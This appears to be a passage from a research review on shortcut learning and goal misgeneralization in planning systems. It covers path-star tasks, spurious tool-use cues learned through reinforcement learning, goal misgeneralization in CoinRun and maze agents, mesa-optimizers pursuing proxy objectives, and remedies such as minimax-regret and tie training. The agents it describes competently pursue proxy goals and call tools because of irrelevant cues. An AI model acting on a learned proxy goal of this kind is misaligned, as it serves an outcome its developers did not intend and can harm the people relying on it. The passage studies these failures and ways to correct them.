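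### Testing for the shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs with labels drawn from 100 numbers. GPT-Mini is a small transformer, the standard design for language models, which they trained from scratch. GPT-2 large is an older, larger transformer that had already learned from ordinary text. Mamba has a different design. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so unfamiliar sizes cannot explain a failure. These are the results in per cent for five arms with four nodes each after the start:

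| Model | Correct route, ordinary training | Follows a randomly chosen arm | Correct route, teacherless training | Correct route, reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini | 19.1 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| GPT-2 large | 19.4 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Mamba | 20.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 99.1 |

After ordinary training, all three networks did no better than guessing, although they fitted the training data perfectly. For the second column of results, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each network a random neighbour of the start as its first node and checked whether it followed that arm to the end. These results show that the networks had learned to follow edges, but not that they couldn't plan, because even a good planner placed on the wrong arm would have no other valid way to continue. The evidence that they couldn't plan is their accuracy on the first node, which was also no better than guessing.

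GPT-2 large did no better, at 18.9%, when it had to predict only the first node and the cheat could not arise. Predicting that node is therefore hard to learn even without the cheat, and the cheat leaves the model with that task.

In the path-star task, the model fails at the first step rather than through small errors that accumulate. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, yet GPT-Mini completed even very long arms almost perfectly when given the right first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan's conclusion that no program wrapped around the model could repair the failure is too strong for this task. A program could check where each route ended and, if it was the wrong node, make the model try another arm, at most five times. But the program would then be doing the search that the model had failed to learn.

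Teacherless training replaces the revealed nodes in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so the model must produce the whole route from the graph alone. GPT-2 large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then worked back, as one would expect if it had found the backward solution. But it failed completely on graphs with two arms of 19 nodes and on graphs with twenty arms of four. The networks trained from scratch usually couldn't fit the training data. Teacherless training also helped GPT-Mini learn three-digit addition from fewer examples.

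In reversed training, the networks learn to give the route from goal to start (47, 2, 19, 64, 7). On the way back, each node has exactly one edge leading into it, so the networks can solve the whole task by copying the node at the other end of that edge. The near-perfect scores show that the networks can follow edges and that the order of the answer matters, but the reversed task doesn't require them to look ahead.

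### When the task becomes learnable

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two million graphs and eleven training runs for each setting. Ordinary training again failed every time, but every run succeeded when the goal came before the graph in the prompt and the edges of each arm were kept together and in order. This success shows little about planning, because the first node is then a fixed distance before the goal in the list of edges, and a model can find it by counting positions.

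Frydenlund also found that the networks were overfitting. With five arms, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible combinations of a graph and a goal, so hardly any graph appears in training with more than one goal. A network can then link the right first node to any accidental pattern among the labels. Showing the same graph again with a different goal, and therefore a different answer, counters this by varying the goal independently of the rest of the prompt. With this change, a teacher-forced network that reads the whole prompt before writing solved the three-arm task in five of eleven runs, but never the five-arm task. The standard design for language models, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, still failed in every run.

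Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got the standard design to learn the task. Generating new graphs throughout training, using fewer labels and putting the question first were not enough. Several further changes worked on small graphs:

- hiding some of the revealed nodes or replacing them with random ones
- naming a node partway along an arm as the goal
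- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on path-star graphs

The second and third changes leave the cheat fully available, but they work because they provide easier versions of the same problem. In the five-arm example, a goal of 64 requires no look-ups, a goal of 19 requires one and a goal of 2 requires two, so the network can learn the backward search step by step. The cheat alone therefore does not make the task unlearnable. This refines Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation more than it overturns it, because they also blamed the loss of intermediate lessons.

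Frydenlund's results are fragile. Naming a node partway along the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions like those of the original experiments, and no method kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) identifies one reason published results disagree: some researchers generate new graphs for every training step, while others use the original, harder method of training on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs.

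In another of Frydenlund's experiments, networks had to list the first and last node of every arm before answering. The networks identified both sets of nodes but couldn't match the first nodes to the last, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm, not in planning. That conclusion depends on what counts as planning. Tracing one arm involves no choice between alternatives, but a network that has to trace it internally before writing the first node still has to compute a consequence several steps ahead.

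Other training objectives also help, though not consistently. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained networks to rank the tokens that come next. On the five-arm task, only this method gave perfect results, while predicting several future tokens at once failed. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) used a binary tree, which removes the cheat because it branches at every intermediate node. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction then began to learn to plan, but those trained to predict several tokens still did better. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in varying orders, solved the five-arm task almost perfectly. The useful training signal came only from filling in the route backwards.

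Next-token prediction can therefore learn this kind of planning, despite claims that it cannot. A narrower claim has held up well: if every example has the same form and revealing the answer during training makes most of it easy to predict, the model may not learn the one important decision. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found that models did no better than guessing in this setting. Bachmann and Nagarajan also suggest, but did not test, that the same effect stops models from planning story plots. Large text collections contain problems of many lengths and forms, which is the variety Frydenlund's networks needed.

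Models that write out their reasoning can also get around the problem by writing the arm backwards and then reversing it. Frydenlund's networks learned this easily when the training data included the backward route, but they did not discover it when they could list the arm's nodes in any order. Reinforcement learning might help a model discover this method, because it rewards the finished answer without revealing the route. But *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses a similar task as a difficult problem for reinforcement learning, because a single wrong node reduces the reward to zero.

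### Planning problems with new names

The numbers in a path-star graph have no meaning, so a model cannot solve the task by recalling what it has read about them. Most planning tests for language models, however, use ordinary words. In the classic Blocksworld problem, a robot hand builds a required stack by moving one block at a time, and it may pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. A model that has read many solutions might write a good plan by following the usual order of words such as "unstack" and "put down", without checking that each move is allowed.

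PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of the block-stacking problem Blocksworld but replaces the familiar names with unrelated words. In an invented example, "pick up" might become "admire" and "clear" become "wet", so a planner could admire an object only if it was wet. Translating the words turns every valid plan for one version into a valid plan for the other. A planner that relied only on the rules would do equally well on both, so a lower score on the renamed version shows that the names affect its decisions. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite PlanBench among several early reports of language models failing planning tasks framed as word problems.

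The model may score lower because it had been recalling plans it had seen, or because the new words suggest misleading meanings. Comparing its scores on unrelated words and on random strings of letters helps separate these explanations, because random strings suggest much less meaning.

Equal scores can also mislead. If the renamed problems are public, their solutions may appear in later training data, so a careful test uses new names each time. A model that writes out its reasoning might also translate the problem back into blocks before solving it, and so pass the test while still depending on familiar wording.

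### Cues that trigger a search

An agent that chooses between tools can also respond to wording that is irrelevant to the task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. The reward depended only on the final answer.

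In each training run, Yang and colleagues added one irrelevant cue to every factual question. One cue was a label resembling an entry in a web index, another was the tag "REFERENCE", and the third was an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the same cue. Since each problem was otherwise unchanged, the difference in how often the agent searched measures the effect of the cue. These are the search rates in per cent on two sets of problems:

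| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Answer tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

Adding one of these cues raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points in agents trained without cues, so the training caused nearly all of the effect.

Checking final answers would not reliably reveal this shortcut. The web-index label raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. An agent can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. The answer tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. That drop is larger than the rise in searching, so the extra searches probably do not explain all of it.

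Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems in training and then testing the agent on factual questions. Its Python use was not clearly higher than that of agents trained without the cues. During training, the agent's accuracy in mathematics had stayed between about 45% and 50%, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. Yang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts form only for tools the agent has learned to use well.

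"Competence" may be the wrong word for this, since the difference is in how much the model improved. In the study's tests before training, it answered about 58% of the DeepMath problems correctly but only about 25% of the factual questions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies a rise in reward, so if learning to search brought most of that rise, training would also strengthen a cue that was always present. With only two tasks and two tools, the experiment cannot rule out other differences between them as the cause.

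The meaning of the cue also mattered. When Yang and colleagues added code-like cues to the factual questions, the agent learned to search just as usefully, but the cues later raised its search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. The model had probably associated the web-index label with searching before this training began.

In a further experiment with the answer tags, Yang and colleagues varied the percentage of cued training examples that were factual questions:

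| Cued examples that were factual questions | Increase in DeepMath search rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

This looks like a threshold between 70% and 80%, but each figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the same threshold applies to other cues or longer training.

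Their remedy is to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call costs half a point:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls.

An agent that solves a mathematics problem but searches twice now earns nothing instead of the full point. With this reward, none of the three search-like cues raised the search rate by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on mathematics did not fall overall. However, these tests cover only mathematics problems, for which never searching is the right policy, so they do not show whether the agent would still search when a factual question required it. The method also depends on the judge, which could respond to misleading cues of its own.

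### Shortcuts stored in memory

The cues in Yang and colleagues' experiments had to be in the prompt, but an agent with a memory can retrieve misleading text itself. *The Trap of Trajectory* tested four memory systems on the household tasks described earlier, and also on science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. There too, memory generally improved ordinary performance but increased spurious reasoning. The systems retrieve entries that resemble the current situation, whether useful or misleading, so retrieving fewer entries would reduce both kinds.

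Choosing what to store can create correlations too. A system that keeps only records of successful attempts selects cases in the same way as the laboratory that discarded its failed recordings. In the online shopping tasks, spurious reasoning of this kind rose from 11.7% for the model Qwen3.6-27B without memory to 86.4% with AriGraph, one of the memory systems. A misleading entry could also affect decisions several steps after the agent retrieved it, although accuracy sometimes partly recovered.

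The paper proposes a correction called CAMEL, which changes how the system stores and ranks entries. Many memory systems represent each entry as a list of numbers and retrieve the entries whose numbers are most similar to those of the current query. Entries written in the same place and during the same part of a task share some of that context, so CAMEL subtracts their average:

corrected entry = original entry − average of the entries from that step.

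Suppose an agent at a kitchen counter stores one entry as (5, 1) and another as (5, −1). Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The shared 5, which might represent the counter, no longer influences retrieval. This could remove useful information if the location matters to the decision.

When retrieving entries, CAMEL also looks for patterns in the numbers that vary more between steps than within them, and ranks entries lower if they depend heavily on these patterns. It avoids the selection problem by storing entries based on how much they differ from existing ones, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded.

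In the paper's tests with the language model Llama 4, CAMEL reduced spurious reasoning with AriGraph on the household tasks from 46.2% to 27.2% when the common cause was recorded and from 61.8% to 42.5% when it was hidden. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 71.6% to 83.2%.

But the reported improvements are suspiciously regular. For both AriGraph and a second system, G-Memory, the three kinds of spurious reasoning fell by 19.0, 19.3 and 18.4 points on the household tasks, and by the same amounts on the science experiments and the shopping tasks. In five of these six combinations of system and task, ordinary accuracy rose by exactly 7.6 points. Separate experiments, each averaged over six runs, would be very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point. The figures for CAMEL therefore need independent replication before anyone relies on them, and the paper's measurements of memory without CAMEL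 also deserve caution.

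## When the planner pursues a proxy goal

The label that made Yang and colleagues' agent search the web is a trigger that makes one particular action more likely. A spurious feature can also become a goal. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a building where the parcel room is always next to a red door. It might learn to turn left whenever it sees a red door, or it might learn to go to the red door from wherever it starts. With either rule, the robot delivers every parcel in the training building. If the red door is somewhere else in a new building, a robot with the first rule makes a wrong turn and probably ends up in an arbitrary place. A robot with the second rule successfully plans a route to the red door and leaves the parcel in the wrong room.

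The red door is then a proxy goal, an outcome that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the system pursues instead. If the training objective was correct, researchers call the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations goal misgeneralization. This can happen because the training data are underspecified, so both goals earn the same reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a competent system with the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent system causes accidents.

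An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) supports the argument. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changed each time. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The experimenters then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it past every obstacle and kept losing reward, even though its past reward was one of its inputs. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck.

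A trigger can still be as deadly as a proxy goal. A car that follows the brake-light rule would hit the first pedestrian in its path, even though it isn't heading for the wrong destination.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, collecting the coin only by accident.

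Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on some levels with the coin at the end and others with it placed at random. When just 2% of training levels had random placement, agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced this failure further. A reader commenting on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (Koch and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the same experiments, judged from the graph that the 2% had cut these failures to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin's position varied more.

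The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization. It describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, but a further test by Langosco and colleagues suggests that the agent had instead learned to move right. Their network has an actor, which chooses the next move, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest near the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it in all 114 cases and kept going right. Because the critic had learned to value the wall but the actor had learned to move right, correcting the critic alone might not correct the behaviour.

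### Corners, colours and keys

In a second game, the agent is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is harder to explain than the first result, because these agents could have learned from their training mazes that the cheese was not always in the corner.

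In another version, location was not a useful cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because nobody had told the agent whether colour or shape mattered.

In a third game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons that the game displays in a corner to show what the agent is carrying.

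Shah, Varma and colleagues found a similar failure outside games. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer works out sums such as j + o − 6. Each example had two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked for 6 + 2, it often replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied. The researchers describe the proxy goal as asking at least one question before answering. Gopher could equally have been copying the format of the examples, which all begin with a question.

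### Goal or reflex

The same doubt applies to CoinRun. Koch and Langosco suggest that the agent learned to move right because that policy is very simple. An agent can move right and jump when it meets an obstacle without pursuing any goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained *CoinRun* agent with a policy that ignores the screen and randomly cycles through three moves: right, up and to the right, and down and to the right. Across 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the cycling policy 55.50%. With so many levels, the gap is too large to be due to chance, but the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for it. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

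This comparison shows that the agent hardly uses the coin. It doesn't show that the agent has no goal, because an agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level would also collect coins only by accident. How often each policy reached the end would be more informative, but Armstrong and colleagues do not report it. Their result still weakens the claim that CoinRun demonstrates competent pursuit of a goal, since a policy that cannot see the level collects almost as many coins as the agent.

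In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two controllers to decide, at each step, whether a CoinRun agent should act for itself or take advice from an expert. One controller received the screen as input, and the other received only the agent's internal activations. The controller with the screen requested advice 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller with the activations requested advice more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the activations contain no information about the coin.

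That conclusion is plausible but slightly too strong. The activations came from one late layer, and a controller may not use all the information it represents. Koch and Langosco had earlier found several internal features that responded to scenes with coins, usually mixed with other things such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. Langosco and colleagues' agents also missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible. Even without representing the coin, a network could still represent the end of the level and steer toward it.

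One way to tell a goal from a reflex is to observe the agent when its usual movements no longer lead to the usual outcome. Suppose the only route to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level began with a long detour to the left. An agent that had only learned to move right and jump would get stuck against the barrier, while an agent steering toward the end would take the detour. An agent with a destination should also stop when it arrives, but the agent at the permeable wall did not. Its goal could still be to get as far right as possible, but that is hard to distinguish from a habit of moving right.

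The maze gives better evidence of a goal. The walls differ from maze to maze, so no fixed sequence of moves leads to the upper right corner, and the mouse must sometimes move away from the corner to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. It compares how likely a path is if something is pursuing one of many possible goals, p_agent(path), with how likely it is if a fixed rule without a goal is producing the moves, p_device(path). Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and, on average,

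p_agent(path) > p_device(path).

The experimenters tried the test on paths in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading competently to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, but only 0.0674 for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved. However, the experimenters constructed these paths themselves, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so the results do not establish what the CoinRun agent is doing.

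The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) shows why goal misgeneralization needs to be distinguished from capability failure. Its example of goal misgeneralization is an agent that had learned to reach a fixed goal past a fixed patch of lava, and got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The agent had probably learned a route, and by Langosco and colleagues' definition this is a capability failure.

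Consistent choices are another sign of a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fetch an object of a given colour and shape from a maze, then tested them in mazes with two objects. They gave each object a score for each agent, so that

P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. If the agent's choices were erratic, no set of scores would fit them. Training had not required the choices to be consistent, because the agents had never been rewarded for choosing between two goals. The result does not show whether the network represents a goal internally, because objects that attract the agent to different degrees would produce the same pattern.

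Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Which feature the agents follow seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes, so a developer can't rely on a general rule. Agents that learned to fetch one object and then another also tended to keep pursuing features of the first, even when the second stage of training never rewarded those features.

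### Proxy alignment and internal search

Three years before the CoinRun paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, described how a learned system could come to pursue a proxy. Their account concerns a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for the plan that scores highest on some internal objective. Training selects the network's weights θ by how well the resulting behaviour π scores on the developers' objective. The network selects its behaviour by its own objective:

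θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Training sees only the behaviour, so it cannot directly select for an internal objective that matches the developers'. Proxy alignment is the case in which the internal objective is a proxy that produces good behaviour on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two simple forms, using a cleaning robot:

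- In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy causes the intended result. A robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean the floor, until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it again.
- In instrumental alignment, the intended result is a means to the proxy. A robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner will also clean the floor, until it discovers the soil in a potted plant.

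A proxy may lead to the intended result, as in Langosco and colleagues' game, where collecting keys led to open chests in training. More generally, a third factor may increase both the proxy and the intended result.

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect proxies: underspecification and the computation that a proxy can save. People who care about food and avoiding pain don't have to work out how each meal or stubbed toe affects their chances of reproducing. Similarly, a network that pursues a convenient proxy can use more of its computation to find a good plan.

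The argument assumes that the network searches and that it has an objective separate from the rest of its computation. The formula also assumes that the network finds the best plan for that objective. The CoinRun evidence does not establish these assumptions, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Shah, Varma and colleagues avoid the assumptions by defining goals through behaviour: a system misgeneralizes its goal if it has the abilities needed for the intended task in the new situation but behaves as if it were performing some other task well. That definition covers Gopher's unnecessary questions, but it gives less reason to expect the system to find an unfamiliar way to reach the proxy, as the robot does with the potted plant.

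### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for internal plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing game. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A bad push can make a level impossible to solve, so it helps to look ahead. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

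Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things from the numbers for a single square: the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes changed when the first route turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

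To find out whether these plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. Normally the agent takes the short way. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short way, and a direction of movement at the start of the long way. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long way. For comparison, they repeated it with directions from untrained probes. These are the success rates in per cent:

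| Layer changed | Walking, trained probe | Walking, untrained probe | Pushing, trained probe | Pushing, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The internal plans therefore help determine what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates alternatives is weaker, since it consists mainly of selected examples.

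The agent planned to put boxes on targets, as its designers intended, so the study does not show a shortcut in these plans. No later study appears to have found a network that plans internally toward a proxy goal. One could look for this by training a Sokoban agent only on levels with all the targets in one corner, then moving the targets elsewhere and checking whether the decoded paths still led to the corner.

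### Varying the training levels

If a proxy goal survives because it earns full reward in training, the obvious remedy is to include situations where it earns less. Shah, Varma and colleagues tried this in a game where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. Shields protect the agent but earn no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a world without monsters, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, while an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not.

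How much variety is enough depends on the task, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a safe rule of thumb. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on mixtures in which a small share of levels distinguished the proxy from the true goal. In a maze with the cheese usually in a corner, and in a game with keys and chests, agents pursued the proxy until these levels made up about 10% of the mixture. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

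They attribute this to ordinary training, which maximises average reward. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum.

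Minimax-regret training uses a different objective. Regret is the reward that the best policy would earn in a level minus the reward that the current policy earns. The method looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mixture of levels that is worst for it:

minimise over policies [maximum over mixtures of levels (regret)].

The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in the hundredth maze, however rare that maze is. The part of the training program that selects levels with high regret, called the adversary, will therefore keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

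Real training programs only approximate this. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The most flexible method worked in all three environments at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000, but only when the program could calculate regret exactly by solving each level. Normally the program has to estimate the best possible reward on a level from the agent's best score so far on that level. In the game with few chests and many keys, the agent rarely achieves a high score by chance, so the estimate is too low. The most flexible method did worse than ordinary training in that game when it used this estimate.

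The method also requires that training can include levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and that the rewards in those levels are correct. If no training level separates the cheese from the corner, the adversary has no such level to choose unless it can create one by editing. These levels are easy to produce for a game, but for a planner in a city or a hospital, somebody has to think of the relevant variation or build a simulator that can produce it.

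### Asking for help and extending concepts

Another approach is to let the agent ask for guidance in new situations. Trinh and colleagues had a CoinRun agent ask an expert, a second network trained with randomly placed coins, whenever it was uncertain which action to take. Even rare requests improved its results. However, it asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that doesn't register the coin has no reason to become uncertain when the coin is in the wrong place. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain, and about as well as using a detector trained to recognise unusual scenes.

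Concept extrapolation tries to identify the possible goals before choosing between them. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with misplaced coins, without reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these scenes with the training levels and produced two reward functions that fitted the original rewards but differed on the new scenes. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A version that pursued the average of both functions, without human input, reached 65.42%.

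Armstrong and colleagues call the first result a more than fourfold improvement, but that figure compares the agents' leads over the cycling policy (16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the ordinary agent). The ACE agent also had extra practice in levels with misplaced coins, so part of the gain may have come from that practice. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The result is hard to check because ACE is proprietary.

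### Training on ties

Tie training addresses systems that learn from comparisons, where each training example contains two options and a label for the better one. A common loss for such data is the one in the earlier worked example, except that the margin is now the preferred option's score minus the other's. Suppose two options are equally good, but a model scores the longer one 2 points higher because it has learned to favour length. Tie training includes the pair twice, once with each option labelled as better. The label that favours the longer option pushes the weight on length up with a strength of 0.12, while the opposite label pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. The weight therefore shrinks, and the two pushes balance only when length no longer affects the score. Features that make an option better are equal in both options, so the pair does not change their weights.

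*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) credits Moya and colleagues (2026) with showing that training on ties, or pairs of equally good options, reduces reliance on spurious features overall. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to choose the better of two hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with a hotel's value. When they reversed the correlation, the model chose correctly in 64% of cases. Adding ties between hotels with very different irrelevant details to the training data raised this to 87%, while adding ties between hotels with similar details raised it only to 77%. Accuracy on familiar data stayed at 92% when the tied hotels had very different details.

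Developers can use ties without knowing which feature is spurious, as long as it differs between some of the tied options. However, they must recognise when two options are equally good, and a judge who favours longer answers would get this wrong. *Selective Tie Learning* aims to make the method more efficient by choosing, from a fixed pool, the ties that most affect the model's reliance on spurious features. The hotel experiment involved single choices between two descriptions, so it does not show whether ties would stop an agent from steering toward the wrong place over a long series of moves.

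## Detecting shortcuts by changing the planner's input

When experimenters moved the coin in CoinRun, they already suspected a particular shortcut because they had designed the training levels. The same is true of the robot tests that crossed tasks with visual cues, the planning problems with new names, and Causality9k, which paired one stretch of past motion with several destinations. Someone who receives a finished driving planner usually doesn't know which shortcut to suspect. They can instead remove or alter each element of a scene in turn, hold the rest fixed, and measure how much the plan changes.

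### Measuring influence

For a planner f and a scene x, the influence of element i is the distance between the plan with it and the plan without it:

rᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(x without i)‖.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, applied this test to PlanT 2.0, a planner trained by imitation. Its input is a list of nearby road users with their positions, headings and types, plus a road map, a speed limit and a route. They deleted each road user in turn in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and recorded the change in planned speed, Δv, and the average displacement of the planned path, d.

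Small changes mean little here, because merely shuffling the order of the list also moves PlanT's plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez therefore measured the effect of shuffling and took its 99th percentile, 2.0 metres per second for speed and 1.5 metres for the path, as a noise floor. Their measure is

R = max(Δv / 2.0, d / 1.5),

and an object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. If deleting a slow car raises the planned speed by 3 metres per second and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, R is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the car is relevant. The floor is high. An object that changes the planned speed by 1.9 metres per second, almost 7 km/h, falls below it.

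The order of a list is irrelevant to driving, so this sensitivity is a fault in itself. It is a shortcut only if the order correlated with the right action in the training data, and the shuffling test does not show that it did.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that reading the planner's attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the input feeds into the output, is a poor substitute for running the planner again for every object, though it is quicker. On straight single-lane roads, when the most precise setting of one attention method singled out one object, that object influenced the plan only 27.9% of the time. In scenes where two objects influenced the plan, the most sensitive setting found about half of them. Attention tended to concentrate on the vehicle directly ahead, perhaps because the expert that PlanT imitates adjusts its speed to that vehicle.

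### Why influence alone does not reveal a shortcut

If a planner brakes for an object, deleting that object from the input changes the plan, so the object gets a high influence score. This happens whether the object is a pedestrian, which the planner should brake for, or a mailbox, which it should not.

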